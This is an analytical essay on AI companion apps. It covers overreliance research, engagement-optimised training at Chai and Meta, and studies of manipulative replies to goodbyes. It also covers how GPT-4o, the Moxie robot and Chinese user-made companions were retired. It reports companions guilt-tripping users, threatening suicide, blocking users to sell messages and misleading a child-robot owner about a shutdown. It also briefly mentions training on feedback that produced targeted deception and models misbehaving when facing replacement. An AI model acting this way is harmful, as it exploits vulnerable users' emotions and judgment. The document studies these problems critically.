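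*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with AI companions, comes closer to attachment. Some users came to depend on a companion for advice after it had repeatedly supported them. One companion, Alaric, tended to respond with emotional support and expressions of care, which may have reinforced a user's reliance on their romantic relationship. Someone in such a relationship may want to follow the companion's advice to avoid hurting it, regardless of whether the advice is good. Knowing how a companion works could matter here, even if it makes no difference in a geography quiz, because a user who is sure that the companion cannot be hurt has less reason to give in. She may still feel guilty, just as one user felt mean for telling Day absurd stories.

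In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argue that emotionally dependent users may struggle to recognise when to doubt a chatbot's replies. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people more susceptible to a chatbot's influence on their beliefs. An experiment could provide some by giving attached users the same advice from their own companion and from an unfamiliar chatbot. If attachment raises deference, they should follow the companion's advice more often.

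### From quizzes to personal advice

Unlike advice about whether to leave a husband, a factual quiz has a correct answer, low stakes and an adviser with no history with the user. Colombatto and colleagues caution that a chatbot's apparent capacity for emotion may matter more for advice on relationships or mental health than it did for population figures.

Some findings seem to carry over. Kadambi and colleagues assigned people to discuss biology, US history, healthy living or relationships, and the topic made little difference to the overall pattern of results. Competence may therefore matter for trust in personal advice too, although the participants were mostly young adults who had short exchanges with a new chatbot.

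Ratings of trust are a poor guide to what people do with advice on moral questions. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett), participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but both were equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants instead judged AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, yet made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

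*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether people act on such advice. In this randomised trial, most of the 2,302 UK participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, which suggests that a companion's stored memories could make its advice slightly more influential.

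While 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so did 59.5% of a comparison group that talked to it about hobbies, so many people may count fairly trivial things as following advice. Luettgau and colleagues also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so people were mostly deferring to acceptable advice. The advice brought them no lasting gain in wellbeing over talking about hobbies.

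The researchers told all participants that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution, but most followed the advice anyway. Since every group received this warning, the trial cannot show whether more people would have followed the advice without it. The trial also did not involve users of companion AI or test what participants knew about AI.

Evidence from people in ongoing relationships with an AI is mostly observational. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In some, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, received exact wording and instructions, such as waiting three or four hours, and appeared to send the messages unchanged. Other users called the AI "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some who sent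 AI-drafted messages later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

Such cases make up a small share of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality, the most common severe problem they measured, in fewer than one in a thousand. Rates were considerably higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the usual subjects of companion chat. Problems were also more common when users showed signs of vulnerability. But the researchers usually saw only the conversation, not what the user did next, and they did not measure what users knew about AI. A user who typed "you know better than me" might have misunderstood how Claude works, or might have understood it well and wanted someone else to decide.

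## How companies can exploit what users do not know

In most of these experiments, nobody profited when people took a chatbot's advice, but companies often profit when a companion keeps its user talking. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or extra messages. They can also see what huge numbers of people did after each reply, so they know things about the product that no user could learn from her own conversations.

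### Turning departures into training data

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the maker of the companion app Chai used records of users' conversations to choose replies that held people's attention. Paying raters to judge replies would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers judged them by whether users stopped writing. In the simplest version of their method, they labeled a reply engaging if the user wrote anything back and unengaging if the conversation ended there. They then trained a second model to predict this label. Whenever a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, and the software showed the one that the second model scored highest.

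The company compared this system with the old one on separate groups of users. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of new users who came back on later days rose by more than 30%. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on Chai's chatbots, calls user engagement the "main objective function", the quantity developers try to maximize.

The labelling rule could affect goodbyes even though it does not mention them. Suppose two users write that they are going to bed. One gets the reply "Sleep well" and closes the app, so the rule labels that reply a failure. The other gets "Wait, there's something I never told you" and writes "What?", so the rule labels that reply a success. The rule would still label it a success if the user had written "Leave me alone". A model trained on many such cases could learn to delay goodbyes even if no one at the company had thought about them.

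Meta has used a more elaborate process for the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company refined its model through 15 versions. The main training signal came from trained raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Meta also predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used this prediction to help select training examples. It then tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, and one of them raised a measure of engagement depth by 19.4%.

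The people in these tests saw a character that asked about their day and perhaps seemed to miss them, but they could not tell that a less attentive version had done worse in a comparison the week before.

### Manipulation, persuasion and welcome warmth

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's emotions or gets around her judgment, for an end she would object to if she understood what was happening. Persuasion gives her reasons she can weigh and reject. Warmth also affects her emotions, but if it is the kind she wants, she would still welcome it after learning how and why the company produced it.

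Suppose a user tells her AI companion at midnight that she is about to log off. A companion that reminds her of a job application due at nine is persuading her to stay, and one that tells her to sleep well is being warm. A companion that says, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulating her, because it makes her feel guilty about a harm her leaving will not cause.

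On this definition, a company can manipulate users without planning to. It can also profit from warmth without manipulating anyone. The length of a conversation doesn't show whether the user was manipulated. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) classifies output that steers users toward "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction" as manipulation. Unintended interaction is a good warning sign but not proof, since people also stay up later than they meant to reading a novel and are glad they did.

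### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

A goodbye is a useful moment to study because the user has just made clear that she wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three collections, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The people who talk to the software most therefore give it the clearest notice that they are leaving.

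The researchers then tested six companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged by hand which were manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The wellness app Flourish produced none. The researchers report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps would be 31%.

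Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. It had no paid extras at the time, and its company has a legally stated public purpose, which fits the idea that the need for revenue encourages companies to make apps that press users to stay. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in many other ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a user who has chosen a possessive vampire may enjoy being told that she cannot leave.

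De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

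| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Offer to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
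| Plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The researchers describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, but the baseline was about one message for every four people, and the extra time came to less than a minute and a half. The participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, and had no pressing reason to leave. Someone who has talked to a companion for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore such replies.

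In another experiment, people who were offered "one more thing" were much more curious than those who received a neutral farewell, but they expected to enjoy continuing about as much, so expected enjoyment does not explain why they stayed. The offer worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established bond. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% answered politely. These results show that people may talk longer because they are trying to leave without being rude, and not only because they find a chatbot's replies captivating, as Irvine and colleagues had assumed.

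Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, probably because people wrote a quick retort and left. The anger also suggests a risk for the company, since the plea and the grabbed arm made people more inclined to leave the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally responsible. The offer of "one more thing" kept people longest and had no detectable effect of this kind. A company that kept whatever worked in its tests could easily end up using this offer.

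In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. However, participants in his own experiment did rate the offer as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. They seem to have noticed something but not to have held it against the app. Because they were rating a fictional product, the figures measure what people say they would do, not how many users actually leave.

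### Sixteen people in romantic relationships with AI

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) examines relationships that last for months, rather than a few minutes with Jessie. The researchers interviewed 16 people from seven countries, for about an hour each, who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Nearly all were between 18 and 25, and ten of the relationships were ongoing. Thirteen participants then had a week to fill in a diary with excerpts from their chats, following prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the interviews and diaries.

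Many companions coaxed their users to keep talking. After a man who had felt low told his companion that its words had helped, it asked him to describe the feeling and added that it had "all the time for you". Others claimed to have needs. When a student mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Companions also escalated relationships. One user's romance with a companion began when it ended an essay by thanking its "human partner".

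Some AI companions behave in ways that would be alarming in a human partner. When one woman wanted to break up with her companion on Character.AI, it threatened suicide. Another woman's AI boyfriend would angrily block her after an argument, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such features relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. Such patterns are older than chatbots. Some shopping sites, for example, make customers click "No, I like paying full price" to refuse an offer.

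The study shows that these things happen on a range of products, including general-purpose chatbots. It cannot show how often, because there were only 16 participants, some of whom had already posted publicly about their relationships, and the diary asked them to record key moments. The researchers conclude that companies design these systems to keep users, but their only evidence was the users' reports and chats. A user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. The threat may have come from that description rather than from anything the company wanted.

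### What training in persuasion changed

If companies gain influence from what users do not know, teaching users about it should help them resist. In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) tested two online lessons about voice assistants such as Alexa, each about 25 minutes long. Thirty-six students took the first, which explained why people respond socially to machines and what risks this brings. Another 34 took the second, which covered specific persuasion techniques and ways to counter them. For example, it taught that an assistant can prolong a conversation with praise and questions, and that users may then reveal more than they meant to.

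The students answered the same questions immediately before and after the lesson. An asterisk marks the statistically significant changes.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | First lesson | Second lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness that assistants aim to persuade and sell | 2.75 → 3.21* | 2.98 → 3.73* |
| Trust in assistants with personal information | 2.29 → 1.96* | 2.35 → 1.92* |
| "I can recognise their influence" | 3.31 → 3.08 | 3.00 → 3.44* |
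| "I can avoid their influence" | 3.42 → 3.00* | 3.62 → 3.35 |
| "I can resist their influence" | 3.31 → 3.19 | 3.29 → 3.29 |

Both lessons made students more aware of persuasion and less trusting, but neither made them feel better able to resist it, and after the first lesson they felt less able to avoid it. Markus and colleagues suggest that this was a moment of realisation, which is plausible because someone who has just learned that people respond to machines without noticing has good reason to be less sure of herself. Lower confidence may be an improvement if it was too high before.

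The study had no comparison group, so some of the changes may have come from answering the same questions twice, or from students repeating what the lesson had just told them. The researchers also did not measure behaviour, and how resistant students felt or how many techniques they could name may not predict how soon they would end a conversation. Most of the students rarely used voice assistants, and people are much less attached to an assistant that reports the weather than to a companion.

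### Whether a recognised plea loses its force

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants worked out the likely purpose of her companion's unprompted messages, saying they "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She then said that the companion might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only when they talked. She is only one person, but her account shows that someone can suspect a commercial motive and still feel drawn to the companion.

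Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, said in the interview with Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing this does not change how their brains respond. But many of them may not know that a company could have tested several ways to delay their goodbyes.

Knowledge probably protects users against some tactics better than others. "I need you" works because leaving seems to hurt someone, so it should have less effect on a user who is certain that nobody will be waiting, even if she still feels some guilt. "One more thing" works through curiosity, and she may still be curious after she recognizes the tactic. It might help more to know that the model has usually not written the "one more thing" anywhere and will make it up if she asks.

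Recognising manipulation may also affect whether a user keeps the app more than whether she answers the next message. Even blatant tactics drew answers from people talking to Jessie. In the experiment with the fictional app, people who saw a reply as more manipulative were more inclined to leave, and perceived manipulation predicted this more strongly than perceived politeness did. However, the experiment did not randomly vary how manipulative people believed the same reply to be, so some other reaction to the reply could explain the link.

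The claim that knowing how a product works protects people rests mainly on their own reports of how they would react. A direct test would be fairly simple. Before participants say goodbye, researchers could tell half of them that companies have found that the phrase "one more thing" keeps people chatting, then count the messages each group sends. No published study seems to have done this with companion users.

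### The companies' case

Companies can reply that adults choose these products and often benefit from them. Muldoon and Parke (2025) criticize the industry in *Cruel companionship* but accept that companions may offer cheap, accessible support that eases loneliness. An autistic man in Chen and Hiniker's study paid $40 for a companion that seemed to understand his problems with his family, and thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's later models broke a character's instructions in 5.8% of cases, down from 26.6%, so users were getting more of what they had asked for.

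Strong reliance on a companion is also much more common than visible harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* examined 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, such as handing important judgments to the companion, appeared in 63.2% of them, and signs of harm to the user or their relationships appeared in 10.5%. The harm figure could be too low, since chat logs can miss problems such as neglected friendships. Still, it is a reason not to treat every attached user as a victim.

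The argument from choice has a weakness, though, because users who choose a warm companion have not agreed to every method of keeping the conversation going, least of all methods they have never heard of. Following Tully and colleagues' advice to market to people with low AI literacy would make this problem worse, because those customers would know the least about what they had chosen.

### Telling design from accident

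Companies can also say, often truthfully, that nobody planned the behaviour. A language model can learn to manipulate by imitating its training text (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, 2023). Irvine and colleagues, for example, trained their chatbot on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland, and partings in novels tend to be dramatic.

Companies can also exploit what users do not know by training models on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more of the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. Hearts rose by up to 28% in a live test. But users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and when the researchers pushed this goal too hard, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Nobody had asked for this repetition, and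 the researchers treated it as a fault. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports worse results, in which training on simulated users led to harmful behaviour aimed at particular users.

The model in Meta's experiment learned to say goodbye too often. Rewarding a model for getting an answer would instead discourage goodbyes, but that doesn't prove that such rewards cause manipulative goodbyes. Chai's published method rewarded replies that got an answer, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that produced any. It may have changed its method by then.

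De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies they found came from the companies' instructions, from training or from somewhere else. Their audit could not settle this, because a planned plea and an accidental one look the same on the screen. The company's own records could:

- Hidden instructions that tell the companion to delay goodbyes would show intent. Anyone can look for them in an open-source companion such as Miru.
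- A test that compared several replies to a goodbye and kept the one that held people longest would show intent even if the instructions never mentioned goodbyes.
- If the original model already clung to users before the company added its instructions and training, imitation would be the likelier source.
- If the clinging appeared only after training on engagement, and nobody had tested goodbyes, it probably emerged by accident.

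A company can also profit from a tactic that none of its staff has noticed. It may see that people stay longer with a new version without knowing that the companion's pleading is the reason. Once someone at the company has read the replies and measured their effect, keeping the pleading is a choice. A regulator enforcing legal limits on fostering dependence would therefore need to know what the company found out and when, as well as what it first intended.

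## How companion products are retired

Users don't know when a companion will be retired until the company announces it. The company sets the date and decides how much warning to give and what users can take with them. A company that runs out of money has less choice, but it still learns that the product is at risk before its customers do.

### Six options

Companies have six main options when they retire a companion AI, and they can combine several of them.

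| Option | What users keep | What they lose | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cutoff | Whatever they have already saved | The companion and the chance to say goodbye | Users have no time to prepare |
| Notice | Time to say goodbye, save things and look for an alternative | The companion, on a known date | The company has to keep the service running in the meantime |
| Continued access to the old version | The same model, and so the same manner | Little, unless the company changes the hidden instructions | Running costs, and any safety faults remain |
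| Export of conversations and memories | A record of the relationship | The companion's replies | The files hold intimate details that others could steal or misuse |
| Transfer of the persona to a new model | The name, the instructions and the stored memories | The old model's manner | The result may seem like a stranger with the companion's memories |
| Release of the software | A companion that no longer depends on the company | Technical support | Many users cannot install it, and the company can no longer correct or withdraw it |

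Immediate cutoff is the right choice when a companion is putting people in danger, for example by encouraging self-harm. Giving notice can be hard for a start-up that is short of money, because news of a possible closure may scare off the customers and investors who could have prevented it. The cost and complexity of continued access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models a company keeps, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

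A file of old conversations is enough for a user who only wants to reread them, but rebuilding the companion also requires its hidden instructions and a model that writes in a similar way. A user who does not know this may save all her chats and find out too late that she cannot rebuild the companion from them alone.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu recounts that the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. But it restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), so people with free accounts lost it permanently in August 2025.

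On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and because they preferred its style and warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

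That figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since the total seems to include free users, who could not. It also excludes anyone who talked to GPT-4o only on other days. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

The promised improvements did not give users a lasting replacement either. OpenAI had said that it improved two models in response to GPT-4o's users, but it retired one of them, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

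According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o for longer than individuals. They had access until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions. Individuals kept their old conversations, but newer models would write any new replies.

GPT-4o also remained available through OpenAI's API, a paid service that lets programmers use a model in their own software. A user with the right skills could try to rebuild a companion there, but Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version meant to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so a user whose companion took shape in 2025 would have to use an older version of the model.

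Wu's study of posts with the hashtag #keep4o shows what the protesters objected to. It covers posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies and reposts. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into predefined categories. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 15% were mainly about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, 15% about experiences with GPT-4o, 7% about how OpenAI handled the transition, and only 2% about alternatives. About 23% fitted none of the themes.

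About 40% of the classifiable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand, and some made several.

| Demand | Share of the 27,560 posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond or take responsibility | 46% |
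| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop changing how the model behaves, for example by switching models mid-conversation | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Give fair notice, time to move or an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model long term or let people run it themselves | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer another remedy | 1% |

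Demands for more notice or a fairer transition were much less common than demands to keep the model or hold OpenAI to account. Posting was heaviest around the February retirement, which came with two weeks' notice, rather than in August 2025, when users had none. OpenAI reversed the August removal almost at once but went through with the February one, so this comparison doesn't show that notice is useless. But it does suggest that a warning alone won't satisfy people who think the company should not retire the model at all.

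The percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, using 200 posts, five language models and one human coder, who agreed moderately to well. Nobody has yet checked the coding of themes and demands this way. The average account also wrote almost ten posts, so the figures describe what committed protesters wrote, not what GPT-4o users in general thought.

### Moxie

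Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for children aged 5 to 10, for $799. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported in December that the company was closing because it had failed to raise money. Because the robots relied on the company's servers, they would probably stop working within days.

In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied offered a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children, but no refunds, repairs or customer support. It said it would delete the data Moxie had collected unless a buyer took over the company. It described its advance notice as a courtesy, because its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time. It also acknowledged that some families had only just bought a Moxie, in some cases as a holiday gift.

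Embodied told families that Moxie could not run without its cloud services, but this turned out to be wrong. OSnews' *The Moxie child support robot gets new lease on life* quotes a later letter from the company saying that former members of its technical team were working on OpenMoxie, a program families could run on their own computers. A parent who believed the first statement may already have told a child that there was no hope for the robot. Families could not check the company's claim, because only people who knew the software could judge whether a local version was possible.

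Embodied told owners in its *OpenMoxie Release* that its servers would close by 30 January at the latest, which gave families up to about seven weeks instead of a few days. To keep using their robot, they had to install an update and then set up a server at home. Embodied could not help them, and referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. OpenMoxie kept the robot working mainly for families with the skill and time to follow the instructions.

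Moxie could mislead owners about its own shutdown. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which a woman called Heather asked the robot whether she should keep it on her shelf after the shutdown. Moxie replied that it would like that, because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". The model behind Moxie could produce an affectionate reply without accurate information about the shutdown. A child who heard this could reasonably conclude that her parents were wrong that Moxie would stop working.

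The loss may have been especially hard for autistic children. A Viennese psychologist quoted in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* said that any break in routine is very stressful for autistic people, and that replacing Moxie with another robot would not work. Some families were still paying for their Moxie in instalments.

In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied Embodied's public messages and owners' reactions online. They concluded that the company had no structured way of ending children's time with the robot, so the emotional and technical work fell to parents. They also observed that companies often plan carefully how a child will first meet a robot but pay far less attention to how the two will part.

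People who had not owned a Moxie disagreed about what its maker owed families. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, showed 72 US adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. Participants named the company most often, but many also blamed parents. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue, and many were unsure. Supporters suggested a final update that would keep basic functions working offline, or a subscription of $10 a month. Some opponents pointed out that a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers, while others thought the attachment itself was unhealthy. The level of opposition is notable because the video probably made participants more sympathetic to the children.

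### User-made companions in China

ByteDance and Alibaba removed the companions that users had created on their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July 2026, when new rules against inducing emotional dependence took effect. The chatbots themselves kept running. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that Doubao alone had more than 8 million user-made characters in May 2024, the latest figure available.

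The government had published the rules in April, so the platforms had about three months to prepare, but users had much less time. The journalist 姜 (2026) spoke to more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One, a graduate student called Xiaojing, saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the removal. She had talked to her companion, a video game character, for 673 days.

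Some people did not see the notice, or saw it and did nothing. Three days after the removal, Zhan Wei wanted to talk to her companion about a death in her family and discovered that it was gone. Cheng Yu, who ran a hotpot restaurant and worked until almost one in the morning, knew the date but never found time to think about it. On the last evening she wrote that she was on her way home for dinner, and the app replied that the companion had been deleted.

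Saving a companion was also difficult. According to 姜, users could take screenshots or select messages by hand to import into a separate app, but they could not export a whole chat history at once. Xiaojing could not transfer any of her chats because another user had created the character and made it public. She described its personality to a different chatbot instead, but the replies made little sense and she gave up.

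Doubao offered users three months to move their characters to its sister app, Maoxiang, but its companion features stopped on 15 July. Users could therefore use the extra time to move their characters, but not to talk to them as before. Sixth Tone reports that the two apps' servers are not connected, which made users doubt that a character would still be itself after the move.

Some users got around these limits. A woman called Yezi, who had modelled her companion on a former boyfriend, paid to export 35,000 messages, condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories and set up the companion on another service within days. The new version could no longer keep track of the time, so it could not tell her to go to bed. It also no longer seemed to have a life of its own, but she was still happy to have it. Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, published a free export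 tool three days before the removal, and dozens of people commented that their companions were working again.

These successes may not have lasted. Sixth Tone interviewed a woman surnamed Chen, who may be the same person as Yezi. Chen had also modelled a companion on a former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She had tried Maoxiang and another platform, but neither felt the same.

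### What developers now promise

Anthropic has made the most detailed public commitments about retired models. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, from November 2025, the blogger thezvi wrote that these commitments went further than anything at other AI companies. Anthropic promises to keep the numbers that make up every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews each model before retirement and records its answers, without promising to act on them. After one model asked in its interview for more support for attached users, Anthropic published a trial page of advice on moving between models.

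Anthropic has promised to keep retired models in storage for as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to bring a model back later, but nobody can talk to it while it is in storage. A similar promise from Embodied, which made the Moxie robot, would not have helped Moxie's owners because it would have ended when the company closed.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to everyone who pays for the Claude app, partly because many users loved its character. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company said it was not promising to do the same for other models.

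Anthropic guarantees API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but this policy doesn't cover the Claude app. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists planned retirement dates for each model. On 23 November 2026, for example, the company announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. It has also said that it won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027. The maker of a companion app built on Claude would get this notice, but the app's users would have to rely on that company to pass it on.

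OpenAI's commitments are less specific. In its GPT-4o announcement, it promised to be clear about what is changing and when, but it set no minimum period for ChatGPT users. Enterprise and education customers can turn older models back on for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

Only some of these commitments are for users' benefit. Anthropic's reasons also include research on old models, evidence that some models behave badly in tests when they face replacement, and the possibility that retirement matters to the models. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that the way companies retire models is disrespectful to the models and undermines alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. These concerns could lead a company to preserve a model without helping the people attached to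 it.

### Evidence on gentler endings

No published study seems to have compared the main ways of retiring a companion among long-term users. Kim and colleagues found that a warning softened the end of an experimental interaction, and Do and colleagues compared real discontinuations that differed in many ways besides the method of retirement. Neither tested, for example, whether an export helps people more than a transfer to a new model. Wu also notes little evidence on how well different retirement arrangements work.

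An experiment with a robot arm shows that how something ends can affect how people see the ending. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch with interest. The students then switched the arm off. For half of them, all the motors stopped at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it slowly folded itself up before the motors stopped.

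Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described it in negative terms such as "dying". Of the 20 who saw it fold up, only three used negative terms, and most thought it was going to sleep or returning to its place. The students had spent only a few minutes with the arm, and switching off a machine is not the same as retiring it, so the result is weak evidence about grief.

The gentler ending also made the arm seem more alive (3.09 versus 2.68 on a five-point scale) and more intelligent. A tender farewell from a companion might likewise comfort users at the time but strengthen their impression that someone is leaving them. The company could test this by randomly assigning users to receive either a plain notice or a farewell from the companion, then asking both groups months later how they are doing.

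### When attachment is a reason to retire a companion

A company that has encouraged people to rely on a companion has a strong duty to warn them before retiring it, because the company knows the date and they can't prepare without it. But a company or government may also want to retire a companion because people are attached to it. Wu notes that in August 2025 OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good, though, the reasons it gave were low use and better replacements.

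The case for retirement is that a companion can harm people who would never choose to give it up. Chen told Sixth Tone that her chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, yet she would gladly have paid to get the companion back. If the bond is harmful, keeping the service open prolongs the harm and exposes new users to it. A long farewell could make the harm worse. Yezi spent the last ten days or so before the removal on an imaginary trip around the world with her companion.

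But strong attachment is not always harmful. Another user, Li, also talked to her companion for more than five hours a day, and she credited it with pulling her out of a spiral of self-doubt. Removing everyone's companion treats her the same as Chen. If the bond was doing a user no harm, retirement causes the distress it was meant to prevent.

Users' attachment can be a good reason to retire a companion, but not to retire it suddenly, because a sudden ending is likely to hurt the most attached users most. Li said she could understand the commercial and regulatory reasons for the removal, but not its bluntness. A company worried about dependence could first stop accepting new users, then give existing users an end date, a full export and perhaps a daily limit that gradually falls. An immediate danger would justify a faster cutoff, but the company could still let people save their conversations.

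Users also have reason to be sceptical when a company cites their attachment as its reason for retiring a product, since its motive may be to save money. They cannot see its accounts or its research on dependence. The explanation would be more convincing if the company had already published evidence of harm and stopped advertising the product as a friend.

Some of the duty to warn applies before anyone becomes attached. One participant in the survey by Yang and colleagues wanted companies to tell parents, before selling them a robot, that their child may become deeply attached to it. Yang and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to arrange insurance, a protected fund or a transition plan before they start selling. If Embodied had set aside enough money to run its servers for another six months, it could have given families a firm shutdown date and had time to help them install OpenMoxie.

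## What disclosure duties require and what disclosure can do

Embodied could have told parents before they bought a Moxie that the robot would stop working if the company closed. Lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose something else, that the companion is an AI, which most users already know.

### Four things a provider can disclose

A provider can tell users that a companion is an AI, how it works and what it lacks, what the company tunes it to achieve, and when it may change or end. The table applies each disclosure to a companion that says "I missed you" to a user who has been away for four days.

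| What the provider discloses | What it might tell the user | What this adds to her knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| That the companion is an AI | "You are talking to an AI." | Usually nothing, if she chose an AI companion |
| How it works and what it lacks | "The model did not run while you were away." | Mechanism knowledge |
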